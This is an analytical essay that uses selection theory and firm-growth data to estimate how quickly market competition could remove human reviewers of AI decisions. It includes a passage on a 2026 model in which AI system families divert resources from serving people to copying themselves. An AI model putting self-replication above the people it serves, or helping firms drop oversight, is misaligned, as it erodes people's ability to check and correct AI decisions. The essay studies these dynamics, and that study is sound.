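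Crow compared American women in their late forties in 1910 with those the same age in 1950. The index fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, mainly because fewer girls died before they could have children. He noted that survival and reproduction have "large environmental and random elements", and he thought most genetic selection kept populations as they were by removing harmful mutations or adjusting to temporary conditions. He therefore didn't conclude that people had been evolving at anything like these rates.

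*Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India* gives a similar reason for the change of name. It describes the index as the proportion by which fitness would rise if all differences in births and deaths were selective and fitness were completely heritable. Neither condition holds in practice, so the index gives only an upper limit.

Business closures can raise this limit considerably. Crow calculated the contribution of early deaths to his index by dividing the number of deaths by the number of survivors. If firms with a tenth of the market close in a year, they contribute 0.11. If growth differs as much among the surviving firms as before, the index rises from 0.09 to 0.21, and the largest possible change in the overseen share rises from 15 to 23 points. But if closures are equally common among firms with and without reviewers, they don't change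 the overseen share.

*Universal constraint on nonlinear population dynamics* (Adachi, Iritani and Hamazaki, 2022) derives the same kind of limit from the Price equation and shows that Fisher's theorem is a special case in which selection reaches the limit. The paper measures speed by the time a trait's average would take to move one standard deviation. In the example, this would take a little over three years at the maximum speed, but 200 years at the actual speed.

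The maximum speed of selection is the standard deviation of growth times the standard deviation of the trait, which is √[p(1 − p)]. If all overseen firms grew at one rate and all other firms at another, and the two rates differed by s, the standard deviation of growth would be s√[p(1 − p)]. The maximum speed would then be s·p(1 − p), which would also be the actual speed. Any gap between the two speeds therefore comes from differences in growth among firms of the same type.

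We can calculate the opportunity for selection without measuring the trait. *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* recommends it for traits that are hard or impossible to measure. Sales figures alone would give a limit on how quickly a market could lose oversight. To find the actual speed, we would also need to know which firms have reviewers. *More than just noise*, which models how males compete for mates, separately calculates the total variance in mating success and the covariance between mating success and a trait that each male either has or lacks.

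### When luck hits a whole type at once

Luck that affects many firms at once doesn't average out, however many firms there are. For example, if most firms without reviewers rely on the same AI model, a fault in it could slow them all in the same year. The growth gap would then vary from year to year, which raises the question of whether such shared shocks make oversight decline faster or slower on average.

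*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a result that helps answer this question. It models families of AI systems that compete for resources. The systems in a family share a model and infrastructure, and they spend a fraction of their resources on serving people instead of making more copies of themselves. Each cycle of training and deployment is either normal or includes a shock that hits all the systems.

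Their Lemma B.1 considers the type with the highest expected log growth when it starts out smaller than a rival. If its initial size is a fraction z₀ of the rival's, the expected number of cycles until it catches up is at least

ln(1 ÷ z₀) ÷ (difference in expected log growth)

Suppose firms without oversight grow faster and are initially rare. Then z₀ is (1 − p₀) ÷ p₀, and ln(1 ÷ z₀) is logit(p₀). These firms catch up when they reach half the market, where the log-odds are zero, so the minimum expected time is logit(p₀) ÷ s, the same as the simple formula. If they start with 1 percent of the market and s averages 1 percent a year, they need at least 460 years to catch up, on average.

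The lemma gives a minimum because growth happens in steps. In the final step, the faster type usually moves slightly past its rival instead of drawing level, so its average total gain is a little larger than it needs to catch up. The proof uses Wald's identity, by which the average total gain equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average gain per step.

The same proof shows that the extra time is small. Suppose that each year the growth gap is equally likely to be 5 percent in favor of the firms without oversight or 3 percent against them. The gap then averages 1 percent, and the final step can overshoot by at most 5 percent, so the expected time is between 460 and 465 years. Shocks of this kind make the timing uncertain, but they do not reduce the average wait.

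The lemma applies whichever type grows fastest. In Lo and Zhao's model, the fastest-growing type can be one that spends some of its resources on serving people, because people help it recover after a shock. If people help all systems equally, serving them becomes a pure cost. With a cost of 5 percent per cycle and few shocks, the size of a family that always serves people, relative to one that never does, falls to about 8 percent of its initial value over 50 cycles. Its share of the two families' combined size would take about 86 cycles to fall from 90 to 10 percent. A cycle in the model lasts between three months and a year, so this could happen within a few decades.

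Selection can also be slow in their model when several types grow at nearly the same rate. In simulations of three sets of conditions, the median time for the population to get close to its long-run mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call the delay for an initially rare type a "seed penalty". When the better-adapted type is very rare, making it ten times rarer adds ln(10) ÷ s to the expected time, or about 230 years if s is 1 percent a year. The delay has an upper limit if members of the other type can learn the better behavior and pass it on. The closest equivalent among firms is a manager copying a rival by dismissing the reviewers, and this copying is part of the transmission effect.

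Variation in the growth gap matters most over short periods. *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* shows that yearly values of s add up in the log-odds, so the mean and variance of the total change both grow in proportion to time if the yearly values are independent. With gaps of 5 and −3 percent, the log-odds of oversight fall by an average of 0.04 over four years, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and by an average of 1.0 over a century, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The overseen share could easily rise for several years in a market where selection will eventually make oversight rare.

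## When does chance outweigh selection?

The times in the previous section assume that each type has enough firms for good and bad luck to average out, which won't happen in a market of four firms. If one of two overseen firms loses its largest client, the overseen share can fall by several points in a year, and the other overseen firm may have no good luck to offset the loss.

Biologists call this kind of change drift. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so the frequency of a gene variant changes from one generation to the next even if the variant has no effect on survival or reproduction. These changes have no average direction, but *Structural Drift* explains that a variant that disappears stays gone unless something reintroduces it. Every neutral variant therefore eventually vanishes or takes over the whole population (fixation).

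The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how likely a mutation is to spread through a whole population when both selection and chance, or drift, affect it. His colleague Tomoko Ohta emphasised that many mutations are nearly neutral, meaning that they do slight harm and that whether selection removes them depends on population size. Human oversight could be nearly neutral in the same sense if it costs firms little.

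### The effective number of a market

Suppose each firm's growth in a year includes a random part, εᵢ, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and each firm's luck is independent of every other firm's. To a good approximation, luck then changes the overseen share by

Δp = Σqᵢ(zᵢ − p)εᵢ

Variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(Δp) = σ²Σqᵢ²(zᵢ − p)²

The sum of squared market shares, Σqᵢ², is the concentration index, H. If size is unrelated to oversight, overseen firms account for a fraction p of H. The factor (zᵢ − p)² is (1 − p)² for each of them and p² for every other firm, so the sum is Hp(1 − p)² + H(1 − p)p², which simplifies to Hp(1 − p). The variance due to drift in one year is then

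Var(Δp) = σ²H·p(1 − p)

In the geneticists' idealised population, N individuals each carry one copy of a gene, and every generation is a random draw from the one before. The variance there is p(1 − p) ÷ N. The two expressions match if N is 1 ÷ (σ²H), which gives the effective number of the market:

Ne = 1 ÷ (σ²H)

With four equal firms, H is 0.25. If σ is 0.30, roughly what data on firm growth suggest, Ne is about 44. Ne is larger than the number of firms because chance changes a firm's sales in one year less than it changes an organism's number of offspring. Most firms' sales change by less than a third, while an organism may leave no offspring or several.

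*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) uses the same index to study why economies fluctuate. If firms' growth rates vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of total growth is σ√H. Economists had mostly assumed that such shocks cancel out, as they nearly do among many firms of equal size. With a million such firms and a σ of 12 percent, the standard deviation of total growth would be only 0.012 percent a year.

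Real firms vary greatly in size. In the United States, the number of firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, a pattern known as Zipf's law. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with this size distribution, the median √H was 12 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a million equal firms. This is about as concentrated as an economy of 69 equal firms. Output in the simulation varied by 1.4 percent a year.

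The yearly drift in the overseen share, p, has a standard deviation of σ√H × √[p(1 − p)], so the same few large firms dominate both this drift and the fluctuations in total output. Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. This is fairly good evidence that luck at individual firms can fail to average out in a real economy.

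### The chance that oversight survives

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula from the mean and variance of the yearly change. Let u(x) be the probability that overseen firms eventually hold the whole market if they now hold a share x. This probability must equal its own average over the shares to which the market could move next. If M is the mean change and V its variance, that condition becomes

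½V·u″ + M·u′ = 0

with u = 0 when the share is zero and u = 1 when it is 100 percent. For overseen firms, M is −s·x(1 − x) and V is x(1 − x) ÷ Ne. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, and the solution for a starting share p is

u(p) = (e^(2Ne·s·p) − 1) ÷ (e^(2Ne·s) − 1)

If overseen firms start with half the market, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Ne·s)).

Kimura's example has 4Ns in the exponent because most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a version with a constant for the number of copies. Firms correspond to organisms with one copy of each gene.

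The table applies the formula to a growth gap of 1 percent a year, a σ of 0.30 and a starting share of 50 percent.

| Equal firms | H | Ne | Ne × s | Chance that overseen firms take the whole market | Years until selection matches luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 44 | 0.44 | 39% | 900 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 222 | 2.2 | 10% | 180 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,111 | 11 | 0.0015% | 36 |

When selection is weak, the chance of fixation differs from the starting share by about Ne times the expected change in the first year, an approximation Kimura credits to Alan Robertson. With four firms, the difference is 44 × 0.25, or 11 percentage points, so a starting share of 50% gives a chance of fixation of about 39%.

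The last column compares the trend with the noise around it. After T years, selection is expected to have lowered the overseen share by about s·p(1 − p)·T, while luck has a standard deviation of √[σ²H·p(1 − p)·T]. The two are equal when

T = σ²H ÷ [s²·p(1 − p)]

In a market of 100 firms, the overseen firms' expected loss of market share from selection takes 36 years to equal the standard deviation due to chance. Both are then 9 percentage points, so in about one such market in six, the overseen firms would still have a larger share than they started with.

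In a market of four firms, drift usually decides the outcome before selection can. Kimura and Ohta also calculated that drift alone takes an average of 1.39 times Ne to reach fixation or loss in a market that starts evenly split. That is about 62 years for four firms and 1,500 years for 100. Selection alone takes 460 years to reduce the overseen share from 50 to 1 percent, so it is much slower than drift with four firms and much faster with 100.

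*Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, a study of bacteria that live inside other organisms, gives the usual rule of thumb. Selection decides a variant's fate if Ne × s is far above 10, and the variant is effectively neutral if the product is far below 1. In between, both selection and chance matter. For firms, the product equals 1 when the growth gap equals σ²H, which is 2.25 percent a year with four equal firms, 0.45 percent with 20 and 0.09 percent with 100. A gap of 1 percent is therefore nearly neutral in an oligopoly, but among a hundred firms it slowly decides the outcome.

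Having few firms does not protect a very expensive practice. If the growth gap is 10 percent, overseen firms in the four-firm market have only about a 1 percent chance of taking the whole market.

The same formula applies to a single firm that dismisses its reviewers while all its competitors keep theirs. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear while they are still rare. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) notes that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a large population. The firm's odds are better because its fortunes vary less. In a large market of equal firms, the chance that its practice takes over is 1 − e^(−2s÷σ²), or about 20 percent for a 1 percent advantage, however many competitors it has.

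### Unequal firms and changing numbers

The value of σ is probably the weakest assumption in the oligopoly case, because firms in an oligopoly tend to be large and large firms grow more steadily. Gabaix reports yearly volatility of 30 to 50 percent for individual plants but about 12 percent for sales at the 100 largest American firms. With a σ of 0.12, four equal firms have an effective number of 278. The overseen firms' chance of taking the whole market drops from 39 to 6 percent, and selection matches luck after 144 years instead of 900. Luck would then only partly hide a growth gap of 1 percent in an oligopoly, and 20 firms would be enough to make selection decisive.

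Volatility falls only slowly as firms get larger. If Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, Gabaix argues, the variance of its growth would not halve, because the new stores would be exposed to many of the same shocks as the old ones. In one estimate he discusses for listed firms, volatility is inversely proportional to the sixth root of size, so a firm a thousand times larger would be about a third as volatile. He suspects this overstates the difference, because small listed firms are unusually volatile. If volatility differs between firms, we can replace σ²H with Σσᵢ²qᵢ².

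Unequal sizes also raise H. If one of four firms has 70 percent of the market and the others have 10 percent each, H is 0.52. With a σ of 0.30, the effective number is then 21, compared with 44 for four equal firms. Firm sizes that follow Zipf's law have a similar effect in a large market. With the same σ, Gabaix's million firms have an effective number of about 770. Selection still outweighs chance at that number, since overseen firms starting with half the market would have about one chance in 2,200 of taking all of it.

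The drift formula, σ²H·p(1 − p), can be badly wrong if firm size is related to oversight. If 90 overseen firms each hold 1 percent of the market and a single firm without reviewers holds the remaining 10 percent, the variance due to drift is nearly five times what the formula gives, because the size of the unreviewed sector depends on one firm's luck.

Random growth makes markets more concentrated over time, even when firms start equal. With a σ of 0.30, the concentration index of 100 firms that start equal rises from 0.010 to roughly 0.024 in ten years, about the level for 40 equal firms. Kimura's formula, however, assumes a constant Ne, which would be reasonable if large firms sometimes split up, or if new firms replaced those that closed and copied existing practices in proportion to their market share.

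In a closed market, where no firm enters, splits or closes, concentration keeps rising until one firm has nearly everything. If two firms with oversight and two without it start at the same size, the probability that the largest firm has oversight is about 39 percent after 100 years, 28 percent after 400 and 18 percent after 1,000. Selection always outweighs chance eventually in such a market, because the effect of the growth gap increases in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of luck increases only with the square root of time. But the trailing firms would have to stay in business for centuries. If they close once they become tiny, they can no longer overtake the early leader.

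Entry can have a larger effect than selection or drift. Suppose new firms take 1 percent of the market each year, from existing firms in proportion to their sales, and half of the new firms' sales have oversight. In a large market with a growth gap of 1 percent, entry balances selection when the overseen share is about 29 percent, so oversight never disappears. If none of the new firms has reviewers, entry initially lowers the share by half a point a year, twice as much as selection does.

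In a market with an effective number of 44, entry at this rate is too slow to hold the share of oversight near a balance. The share would stay close to zero or close to 100 percent for long periods, although new firms could bring oversight back after it disappeared.

### Luck that reverses, lasts or hits many firms

A firm that ships a large order in December instead of January has one good year followed by one bad one. This raises σ without causing lasting drift. If growth in one year has a correlation of −1/3 with growth in the next, and the correlation is multiplied by −1/3 for each further year, the variance of long-run drift is half what σ would imply if years were independent. In the four-firm market, Ne then doubles to 89, and the chance that overseen firms take the whole market falls from 39 to 29 percent.

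Luck can also keep affecting a firm for years, for instance when a product that became popular early attracts later customers because many people already use it. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated markets of 50 firms. Each firm had either high skill, which added one unit to its performance, or low skill, which added nothing. Each also drew a luck term when it entered and kept it for life. In every period, the worst-performing tenth of firms left and new ones replaced them, half of them high-skill on average.

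The proportion of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed. When luck followed a distribution with far more extreme values, the proportion rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50 percent. Early rounds mostly removed poor performers, which were more often unskilled. After many rounds, only firms with enormous luck could survive, and an extra unit of skill barely changed a firm's chance of reaching the required level.

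Denrell and colleagues also prove this result for an infinitely large population without replacement, so it doesn't depend on having few firms. They show that the decline occurs when luck has a "long tail", which means roughly that a firm with an extremely high result is about as likely to be unskilled as skilled. If luck changes independently every period, they prove that selection keeps increasing the proportion of skilled firms, whatever the distribution of luck.

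Another of their simulations is closer to the overseen share. No firm closes. In each period, a firm grows by 10 percent if its performance is above the market-share-weighted average and shrinks by 10 percent if it is below. One firm eventually holds almost the whole market. If luck has a long-tailed distribution, that firm is hardly more likely to be skilled than an average firm.

Suppose firms differ in whether they have reviewers instead of in skill, and having none gives a small advantage. If half the firms had oversight at the start, and luck was lasting and long-tailed, the firm that ended up dominant would be almost as likely to have oversight as not. A manager who copied its practices would learn very little about whether reviewers had held other firms back.

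Ordinary markets probably don't meet these conditions. Denrell and colleagues cite evidence that firms' growth rates are only weakly correlated from one year to the next and follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution but no long tail as they define it. If luck lasts but follows a Laplace distribution, the proportion of skilled firms rises and then levels off instead of falling. In simulations where past performance faded gradually, the proportion eventually fell if 90 percent of past performance carried over to the next period, but not if 80 percent did. Their example of an industry that would meet the conditions is one where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which probably isn't true of insurance claims processing.

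In the paper's model, skill is unrelated to risk-taking, but the paper also reviews earlier work that links the two. Selection that removes the worst performers can eliminate practices with high average results if those results vary widely. If reviewers make a firm's results steadier, this kind of selection would help firms that use them.

Growth can instead favour riskier firms, as in the earlier example, where σ was 0.25 for overseen firms and 0.30 for the others. If each type has 50 firms, all with the same starting size and expected log growth, the largest firm in later years will come from the riskier group about three times in four. Steadier growth therefore helps overseen firms where closure is the main danger, but hurts them where a few lucky firms take most of the sales.

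Shocks shared between firms violate the drift formula's assumption that each firm's luck is independent. Gabaix found that growth rates among the 100 largest American firms had average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07, so most of the variation there is specific to each firm. Correlations may be higher in some industries, because firm-specific shocks are more correlated in sectors with stronger supply links, according to an analysis on the economics site VoxEU.

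Kimura modelled shocks that hit only one type by letting a variant's advantage change randomly over time with a variance of Vₛ. This adds Vₛ·x²(1 − x)² to the variance of the yearly change in the variant's share, x, and the added term does not depend on population size. In his example, a variant that starts with a 1 percent share and has an average advantage of one tenth of Vₛ has only about a 3 percent chance of fixation, even in a very large population.

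Kimura's average advantage is the average effect on the variant's share, which differs from a gap in expected log growth. Random variation in the advantage lowers a rare variant's expected log growth by Vₛ ÷ 2, which in his example is five times the average advantage. Lo and Zhao's lemma implies that if the gap in expected log growth stays constant, the faster type will eventually overtake the slower one. But a long run of bad years could nearly eliminate the faster type first.

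Suppose the growth gap averages 1 percent a year but varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Overseen firms that start with half the market then have about a 9 percent chance of reaching 99 percent before they fall to 1 percent. Their chance is similar in a market of 20 equal firms with independent luck, but the 9 percent figure would hold even with thousands of firms if the gap still varied this much. If the standard deviation is 4 points, as in the earlier example with gaps of 5 and −3 percent, the chance is practically zero. These figures leave out any protection that reviewers give a firm when a shared AI model fails.

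### Why near neutrality gives no safety

In the four-firm market with a σ of 0.30, overseen firms have a 39 percent chance of taking the whole market and a 61 percent chance of disappearing. If oversight cost nothing, they would still have a 50 percent chance of disappearing. Across a hundred such markets, oversight would be lost in about 61, with about 50 of those losses due to luck alone and 11 due to the cost of reviewers.

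A neutral trait's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so drift is most dangerous to uncommon practices. If overseen firms start with 10 percent of the four-firm market, their chance of taking the rest is 10 percent when oversight doesn't slow their growth and 6 percent when the growth gap is 1 percent.

Drift can also remove oversight that pays for itself. Suppose reviewers made a firm grow 1 percent faster each year. A large market would almost certainly keep reviewers once half of the market had them, but a market of four equal firms, two of them with reviewers, would still lose them 39 percent of the time. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* describes the same problem in biology. When a population's effective size shrinks, selection removes slightly harmful mutations less effectively, so more of them accumulate.

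When selection is weak, the outcome also depends more on managers' decisions. If each year firms with 2 percent of the overseen sales dismissed their reviewers, and no firm hired any, the expected overseen share would halve in about 35 years, even if oversight had no effect on growth.

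## How strongly do real markets select among firms?

The earlier examples assumed their growth gaps. The real gap for human oversight is hard to measure, because company accounts don't show who checks an AI system's decisions. But economists have used the sales, staff and cost figures in those accounts to find out how much faster productive firms grow than unproductive ones. If we also know how much oversight lowers a firm's productivity, we can estimate the growth gap.

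### Productivity and growth in four countries

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, followed 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. They measured growth as the yearly change in the logarithm of inflation-adjusted sales. Their main measure of productivity was value added (revenue minus all costs except labour) per employee.

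Growth and productivity differed greatly among firms in the same industry. The standard deviation of yearly growth averaged 20 percent in France, 28 percent in Germany, 29 percent in the US and 40 percent in the UK, so 0.30 is a reasonable value for σ. The standard deviation of log productivity averaged between 0.49 and 0.58. In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm that far below it.

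To see whether productive firms expanded at the expense of the others, Dosi and colleagues split each industry's productivity growth into a within-firm part and a between-firm part, much as Melitz and Polanec did for surviving firms. They weighted each firm by its share of employment. With productivity as the trait, the within-firm part corresponds roughly to the transmission effect in the Price equation, and the between-firm part to the selection effect.

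In the median industry, the between-firm part made up 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the US, 6 percent in the UK and −1 percent in Germany. The German figure is negative because employment shifted slightly towards less productive firms. Almost all the growth came from firms changing what they did.

Individual industries varied a lot around these medians. In computers and electronics, the between-firm part was 51 percent in the UK and −3 percent in Germany. In textiles, it was 57 percent in France and negative in the other three countries. This variation makes it hard to name a branch of manufacturing in which selection is reliably strong.

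The split also depends on whether we measure a firm's share by employment or by sales. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees from about 1990 to 2004. For Italy, the between-firm part averaged 41 percent of productivity growth with employment shares and −30 percent with sales shares. Both papers therefore treat the split as a rough first look, then test directly whether more productive firms grow faster.

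### Levels and changes

Dosi and colleagues related each firm's sales growth to its productivity in the same year, its productivity in the year before, and its average productivity over the period. Together, these measures explained on average 19 percent of the variance in growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the US and 14 percent in the UK.

Selection may be weaker than that suggests, because the two yearly coefficients were typically about 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel for a firm whose productivity stays the same relative to its industry. When the paper separated productivity levels from productivity changes, levels explained between 0 and 3 percent of the variance on average, and changes explained nearly all the rest.

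If a firm hires reviewers and becomes 5 percent less productive, then by these coefficients its sales would grow about one percentage point less that year. Its growth would then return almost to normal, so it would lose about 1 percent of its sales only once. The logistic decline described earlier requires the same loss every year. That would happen here only if rivals without reviewers gained another 5 percent in productivity on the firm each year, perhaps by making fuller use of each new AI model.

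Even the single loss may be an overestimate. A firm that wins a large order sells more with the same staff, so its value added per employee rises along with its sales even though it is no more efficient. Dosi and colleagues concluded that past growth generally doesn't predict later productivity, but this doesn't rule out a common cause that raises both growth and productivity in the same year.

They attribute the weak effect of productivity levels to the fact that an industry contains several separate markets. A company that makes small city cars does not compete with one that makes sports cars, so comparing their productivity does little to predict which will win customers. Within each market, the more productive firms may still grow faster. If so, the figures understate selection between direct competitors such as the two claims firms.

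Another regression in the paper is more useful for estimating the effect of a lasting cost. It relates a firm's average growth in 2004–2007 to its average productivity in the same years and in 2000–2003. For a firm with the same relative productivity in both periods, we can add the two coefficients. In the median industry, the sum is about 0.05 in the US and the UK, 0.035 in France and 0.01 in Germany. An American firm in that industry that was always 5 percent less productive than its rivals would grow about a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year.

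The data mostly leave out small and failing firms, on which selection might act fastest. Dosi and colleagues excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees, and their American sample included only firms listed on a stock exchange. They also could not distinguish firms that closed from firms whose accounts were missing for other reasons, so they could not estimate the contribution of entry and exit.

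### Why profits don't turn into growth

Later papers by the same group report that productivity explained roughly 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth in the Italian and French data. This figure needs some care. Bottazzi and colleagues calculated, for each industry,

S² = (slope × standard deviation of productivity ÷ standard deviation of growth)²

For Italian meat producers, S² was 0.048. This is a share of the total variance in growth, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of growth itself. The paper instead treats it as a share of the 22 percent of variance that its full model explains, which would mean that productivity explains about 1 percent of the total. If S² is read as a share of total variance, productivity explained about 12 percent of the variance in yearly growth in both countries. When the paper averaged growth and productivity over four or five years, the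 share was about 4 percent in Italy and slightly less in France.

The 4 percent figure is more relevant to oversight because averaging over several years removes much of the effect of large orders and bad months. The 12 percent figure is a reasonable high estimate.

Bottazzi and colleagues also looked for where the expected chain from efficiency to profit to growth breaks. By the same measure, productivity explained 35 percent of the variance in profit margins in Italy and 42 percent in France, but profit margins explained only 10 and 7 percent of the variance in growth. Productive firms earn more, but many don't use the money to expand, as Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe had argued. A firm that keeps costly human oversight could therefore earn less than its rivals for many years without losing much market share to them.

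### New firms and closures

Selection might be stronger among young firms, which have fewer reserves. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) used a survey that followed American businesses from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Its growth analysis covers 863 firms and 3,720 yearly observations. Productivity explained 19 to 21 percent of the variance in growth, and profitability explained about 1.4 percent.

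Changes in productivity again accounted for almost all of this, and levels for about 0.1 percent. In the simpler of the two regressions, the coefficient on the level was 0.029, so a start-up that was always 5 percent less productive would grow about 0.15 percentage points a year more slowly. This is close to the estimates for established manufacturers, although the firms and methods differ.

The same regressions attribute another 14 to 16 percent of the variance to fixed differences between firms. This is little evidence of heritable variance in fitness, meaning a lasting tendency for some start-ups to grow faster than others. With 863 firms and only about four observations for each, giving every firm its own constant would explain about 23 percent of the variance even if growth were pure noise.

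Unlike the four-country data, the survey records closures. Each year, 9.1 percent of firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 percent in the most productive fifth. Even so, most of the least productive firms survived each year, and about 29 percent of the firms that closed came from the top two fifths.

We can use these closure rates to estimate roughly how much closures add to the growth gap. If log productivity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.55, its average differs by about 1.5 between the top and bottom fifths of firms. A cost of 5 percent would then raise the yearly closure rate by about 0.17 percentage points. If we instead rank firms by their productivity in the previous year, the closure rates are 7.3 percent for the bottom fifth and 4.6 percent for the top, and the estimate falls to about 0.09 points. The second estimate may be better,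 because productivity often collapses in the months before a firm closes. Both would overstate the loss of market share if the firms that close are smaller than average.

Changes in productivity also explained more of the variance in growth among start-ups in low-tech industries (20 percent) than in high-tech ones (11 percent). The figure was 20 percent in less concentrated industries and 17 percent in more concentrated ones. Dosi and colleagues suggest that efficiency matters less in young industries, where firms compete by offering new products and investors may support them through years of losses. Many companies built around AI agents are probably in this position.

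### Canada and the shape of the relationship

All these regressions assume a straight-line relationship between productivity and growth. Dosi and colleagues tested this assumption and found no clear departure from it. But in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) used corporate tax records and found that the growth of firms' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, first rises with labour productivity and then falls, so the most productive firms don't expand fastest.

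The direction of selection would then depend on where a firm is on the curve. A cost that lowered productivity would slow a firm on the rising side but not one on the falling side. Yang and colleagues also found that a 1 percent increase in the dispersion of productivity goes with a 0.06 percentage point reduction in an industry's growth. In the simple version of Fisher's theorem, by contrast, more variation means faster improvement, although the theorem concerns average fitness and the paper measures growth in assets.

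Bérubé, Dostie and Vilhuber, in *Estimation of the contribution of labour reallocation to productivity growth in Canada*, found that most productivity growth in Canadian manufacturing came from improvements within firms, a result similar to the European ones. Movement of labour between firms mattered considerably more after 2000 than in the 1990s, so the strength of selection in a single country can change within a decade.

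### Reasons to expect stronger selection

The usual measure of productivity, revenue per worker, could hide much of the selection among firms. Efficient firms often charge lower prices, which reduces their revenue per worker, while firms with popular products can charge more, which raises theirs even if they are inefficient. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. They found that earlier work had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and had therefore understated both.

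The European studies probably have this weakness too, because they adjust sales for industry-wide price changes and not for each firm's own prices. Their slopes may therefore be too low. The distinction between efficiency and demand also matters for oversight, because reviewers' wages affect a firm's efficiency while customers' trust affects demand.

Selection in the United States may also have been stronger in the past. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) asked why American workers now move between employers less than they used to as firms grow and shrink. They found that firms' employment had come to respond less to their productivity. More similar shocks across firms did not explain the decline, because shocks had become more varied. In an earlier version (2018), they reported that the response among young high-tech firms after 2000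 was between half and two thirds of its 1990s peak.

A return to that peak would raise the slope for such firms by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Oversight would decline faster by the same factor, but this matters less than the tenfold uncertainty about its cost. The larger shocks and weaker response that Decker and colleagues describe also bring a costly practice closer to neutral, because together they raise σ and lower the growth gap.

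Firm size made no consistent difference in the four-country study. Productivity explained more of the variance in growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones in the UK (16 versus 9 percent in the median industry) and the US (19 versus 13 percent). The two groups were similar in France, and in Germany productivity explained more of the variance among the larger firms.

### From a cost to a growth gap

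We can rearrange the formula for S² to find the slope:

slope = √S² × standard deviation of growth ÷ standard deviation of log productivity

If productivity explains 4 percent of the variance in growth, σ is 0.30 and the spread of log productivity is 0.55, the slope is 0.2 × 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.11. If oversight makes a firm 5 percent less productive, so that it needs roughly 5 percent more employees for the same output, the firm grows more slowly by 0.11 × 5, or about 0.55 percentage points a year. By the logistic formula, the overseen share would take about 800 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent.

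The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Source of the slope | Slope | Growth gap from a 5% productivity cost | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity explains 19% of variance | 0.24 | 1.2 points | 370 |
| Productivity explains 12% of variance | 0.19 | 0.94 points | 470 |
| Productivity explains 4% of variance | 0.11 | 0.55 points | 800 |
| Lasting differences, median US industry | 0.05 | 0.26 points | 1,700 |
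| Lasting differences, median French industry | 0.035 | 0.18 points | 2,500 |
| Lasting differences, US start-ups | 0.03 | 0.15 points | 3,000 |

Because the slope depends on the square root of the explained share, tripling the share from 4 to 12 percent shortens the decline by less than half. The first row is an extreme case, since nearly all of that 19 percent came from changes in productivity, and a steady cost of oversight changes productivity only in its first year. Including closures would shorten the times in the lower rows. Adding the 0.17 points from the start-up survey to the American gap of 0.26 points shortens the decline from 1,700 years to about 1,000.

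The selection assumed in the claims market is fairly strong by comparison. If wages make up 40 percent of a firm's costs, employing 5 percent more people raises total costs by 2 percent, which is the cost difference between the two claims firms. Those firms grew at rates about one percentage point apart. Evidence from real firms implies a gap of between about a sixth of a point and one point, with most estimates in the lower half of that range.

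We can test the slope of 0.11 against how productivity growth splits into changes within firms and shifts between them. By Metcalfe's principle, selection should raise average log productivity each year by the slope times the variance of log productivity. The French spread of 0.49 gives a variance of 0.24, so selection should add 0.11 × 0.24, or about 2.6 percent a year. In the data of Bottazzi and colleagues, French manufacturing productivity grew by only about 2 percent a year in total, and most of that came from within firms. The test is imperfect because the French split uses employment and the slope uses sales, but it suggests that 0.11 is too high for lasting differences and that the estimate of 800 years may be too short.

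Several errors could instead make the estimated slope too low. If half of the variance in measured productivity were measurement error that changed from year to year, the true slope would be about twice the estimate. Bottazzi and colleagues found that relative productivity carries over almost fully from one year to the next, so this kind of error probably accounts for less than half of the variance. Differences in prices and products between firms last longer and could lower the estimate more.

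A more basic problem is that these slopes show which firms grow, but not why. Productive firms may also have better managers, newer equipment and easier access to credit, which could help them grow. Dosi and colleagues expected such omitted factors to make the effect of productivity look larger than it is. Reviewers may affect growth in ways productivity doesn't capture, for example by delaying decisions or preventing a scandal. And the data come mostly from manufacturing before 2008, whereas software companies can take on new customers much faster than manufacturers can build factories.

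Even so, a small cost would remove oversight quickly only if it acted very differently from the productivity differences in these studies. With a slope of 0.11, the overseen share would fall from 90 to 10 percent within fifty years only if oversight made firms about 55 percent less productive. In a market of 16 equal firms, drift would be about as strong as selection if oversight had a 5 percent cost.

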